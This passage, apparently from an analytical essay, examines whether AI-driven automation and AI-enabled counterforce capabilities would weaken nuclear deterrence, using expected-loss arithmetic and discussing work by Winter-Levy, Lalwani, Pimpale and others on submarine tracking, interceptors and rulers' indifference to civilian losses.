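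The arithmetic supports the claim, but it is much less certain that authoritarian rulers have a lower D, as the disputes over Soviet leaders and selectorate theory show. The author expects authoritarian governments to have fewer qualms about sacrifice. Yet a low expected loss doesn't always lead to an attack. Between 1945 and 1949 only the United States had nuclear weapons, so it could have attacked the Soviet Union without risking nuclear retaliation. Winter-Levy argues that American leaders held back because they thought the public wouldn't tolerate such an attack, and because they didn't want another war or a reputation as aggressors. A ruler guarded by robots would have less to fear from public opinion, so this precedent is less reassuring in his case.

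*Can the U.S. and China deny AI* models attacks on the computers used to develop AI, and it gives some support to the reader's point about backups. Destroying even 90 percent of a country's computing power causes little delay if its chip supply continues, because so much new equipment arrives every year. None of the modelled attacks in the final year before superintelligence delayed it by more than three years. But the model covers only attacks on computing and chip production, and a nuclear war would probably also destroy power stations, transport and other factories.

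The author's second claim is that automation creates a "perverse strategic incentive" for states to stop caring about their civilians. A ruler could benefit from such indifference in the contest of nerve. If the automated ruler's concern for his civilians fell from 5 to 0, D would be 9, and the highest risk he would accept over a prize worth 5 would rise from 36 to 56 percent. Indifference would also do him less harm at home if governments came to rely on far fewer people, as Palladium's *War by Other Means* expects.

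A ruler can't choose to stop caring about his people the way he can choose to buy missiles. Indifference also helps him in a crisis only if his rivals believe it is real, and speeches like Mao's are weak evidence. Years of visible neglect would be more convincing, but they might also persuade rivals to target him personally, which would leave him worse off overall.

He could gain much the same advantage by protecting his people. Switzerland has enough shelter places for practically its whole population. If shelters and evacuation halved every loss in the baseline, D would fall from 30 to 15, almost as far as automation lowered it. Robots could make shelters much cheaper to dig, though people in them would still need food if crops failed. A state therefore has an incentive to become harder to hurt, which it can do by protecting its citizens or by no longer caring whether they die. Not caring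 costs less than protecting them, which is a good reason to take the author's worry seriously.

The third claim is that leaders are less likely to start a nuclear war deliberately than to seize resources or bargain more recklessly. This fits the example, in which the automated ruler attacks outright only if the prize exceeds 11.2 but takes more risk over much smaller prizes because his D is lower. Over something worth 0.3, a ruler with D at 30 would accept a 1 percent chance of war, while one with D at 14 would accept about 2 percent. If each went to his limit in ten separate crises, without ever choosing to fight a nuclear war, the chance of at least one war would be about 10 percent for the first ruler and 19 percent for the second.

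Other writers expect automation to make crises more common for reasons unrelated to how much rulers value civilians. Gartzke predicts that cheaper fighting will make conflicts more frequent but less decisive. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025) argues that human passions will make machine wars easier to start and harder to finish, with no less suffering for civilians. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* doubts that any government will let machines launch nuclear weapons, but argues that AI could lead people into war through arms racing, miscalculation and the speed of machines. If drones fight one another in minutes, leaders may have no time to notice that they have taken on more risk than they intended.

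The third claim is weakest when a ruler thinks he can destroy the enemy's weapons before the enemy can use them. A surprise attack could then look safer to him than a long crisis, which would give the enemy time to send its submarines to sea.

### Bearing retaliation and preventing it

Retaliation may fail to deter a ruler because he can bear it (a low D) or because he can prevent it (a low p). If AI halved the chance of retaliation from 0.8 to 0.4, the expected loss in the original baseline would fall from 24 to 12, even for a ruler who needed his people as much as ever. The two cases differ greatly for his people, because preventing retaliation spares their cities.

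Winter-Levy and Lalwani argue that nuclear deterrence will probably survive AI because retaliation is so hard to prevent. An attacker would have to find every submarine, mobile missile launcher and silo and destroy them at almost the same moment. Submarines patrol tens of millions of square miles of ocean, where seawater blocks radar, and they are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. One submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads.

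AI could help an attacker find missile launchers and submarines by combining sonar, satellite images and intercepted messages. But Winter-Levy and Lalwani point out that defenders could respond with cheap measures such as netting over roads, decoy launchers and recordings of submarines played underwater. Defenders wouldn't need AI as good as the attacker's. The attacker also couldn't rehearse the operation, since testing it on real targets might look like the start of a war. Delaney and Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, also doubt that a lead in AI would easily overcome a determined nuclear power's ability to retaliate.

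This is a strong case about p, but it does not show that retaliation would still deter a ruler with a low D. In Winter-Levy and Lalwani's argument, an attacker needs to be nearly certain of success because they assume he could not bear much damage. Suppose a president gives the loss of several cities a weight of 380 and the prize a weight of 20. He would need a 95 percent chance of success under the first-strike formula. If automation lowered the weight of the cities by the same proportion as in the baseline, to about 177, he would need 90 percent, which is still high but allows twice the chance of failure.

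Winter-Levy acknowledged that how much damage is unacceptable is a political question, not a technical one. American policy has long treated losing two cities as very different from losing 20, while many academics think a strike with even a tenth of Russia's or China's arsenal would be so devastating that the distinction is pointless. A ruler who didn't need his people would have more reason to accept the distinction than to dismiss it.

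Winter-Levy and Lalwani also allow that AI might advance faster than defenders could adapt. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was at times much better at tracking Soviet submarines than Moscow realized. If a country suddenly got better at analysing data it already collects, its rivals would find the change especially hard to notice. Submarines also take a long time to replace. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that the first American Columbia-class submarine, begun in 2020, was due for completion in 2031, and that the class is supposed to serve until late in the century. Defenders could produce netting and decoys much more quickly and rely on them while building new submarines, but these might not be enough.

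*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) describes in detail how a country with a large AI lead might prevent retaliation. Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, thinks the obstacle has been cost rather than physics. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the defender loses an arms race. If AI did most of the engineering and cut the interceptor's cost to $100,000, the race would favour the defender. The country with the AI lead could also afford fleets of radar satellites and underwater drones to track submarines.

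Pimpale expects this to become possible by the mid-2030s. His assumptions about AI are more cautious than some recent forecasts, but he may be optimistic about how fast a government could build and test the hardware. He also thinks very accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads and reduce deaths in the target country from millions to tens of thousands. Such an attack would produce little fallout and probably too little smoke to cause a nuclear winter, two harms that the attacking ruler could not escape just by preventing retaliation.

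The defender could build more weapons, sabotage the attacker's AI or negotiate a treaty, though Pimpale sees little reason for the leading country to sign one. Fear of such an attack could also be dangerous before anyone could carry it out. Pimpale expects threatened governments to allow less time for decisions and rely more on launching missiles as soon as they detect an attack. Goldstein and Salib made a related argument in Lawfare in March 2025, that states would take serious risks to preserve their nuclear threats if AI endangered them.

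In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a longer version of his analysis, Pimpale treats willingness to accept retaliation as a separate factor from the ability to prevent it. He suggests that authoritarian governments and countries already at war may be more willing to lose a city or two. A ruler who can bear some retaliation does not need to prevent all of it, so modest increases in both factors could together create a serious danger.

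Suppose 100 enemy warheads survive a first strike, and each interceptor has a 55 percent chance of stopping one, the figure Pimpale gives for the 44 interceptors the United States has now. Assume that the interceptors succeed or fail independently and that the enemy uses no decoys. A ruler who will accept two hits needs to fire five interceptors at each warhead, or 500 in all, while one who will accept about 20 hits needs only two per warhead, or 200.

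The same calculation applies to the defender's warheads. If the attacker could keep firing five interceptors at each one, about one in 54 would get through. The defender would need roughly 110 surviving warheads to land two, and more than 1,000 to land 20. China has only about 600 warheads in total, and Britain about 225.
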